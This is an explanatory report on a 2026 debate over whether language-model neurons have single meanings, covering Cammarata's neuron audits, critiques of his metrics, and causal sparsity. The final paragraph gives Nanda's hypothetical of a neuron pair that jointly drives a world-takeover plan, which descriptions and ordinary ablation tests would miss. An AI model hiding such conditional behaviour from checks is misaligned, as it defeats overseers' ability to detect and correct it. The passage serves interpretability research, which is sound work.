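In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which made the question of what neurons represent more prominent. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. In an early image model, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata points out that both contain a V-shaped outline, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames. He thinks many neurons respond to one pattern at first and later to related ones as well.

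IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* describes Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole seems to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second audit, of the older GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

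The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement, since the two figures come from different models. The two GPT-2 XL figures are easier to compare, but they still depend on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines this too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found a pattern in 82% of random directions, which is a good reason to want a control here. If people or AI tools could also find one main job for most random directions in Qwen3-32B, the 90% figure would be weak evidence about neurons in particular.

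The audits would not establish causal sparsity even if every description were right. A neuron can have a clear meaning and almost no effect, like the French neuron in the larger Pythia model, and a behaviour can depend on thousands of neurons that each have a clear meaning. A second Goodfire essay, "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis" by Tigges and colleagues, is more relevant to causal sparsity. Shilov and colleagues cite it as evidence that computation in another Qwen model is sparse in neurons, and say that the essay's short descriptions can be used to predict when a neuron will be strongly active.

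Nanda also worries that a correct description of a neuron may be incomplete. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron for pointed objects contributes to a plan to take over the world, but only when a neuron for socks is also active. Neither neuron's description would reveal the plan, and a test that removed or kept neurons on ordinary prompts would miss it unless both happened to be active.
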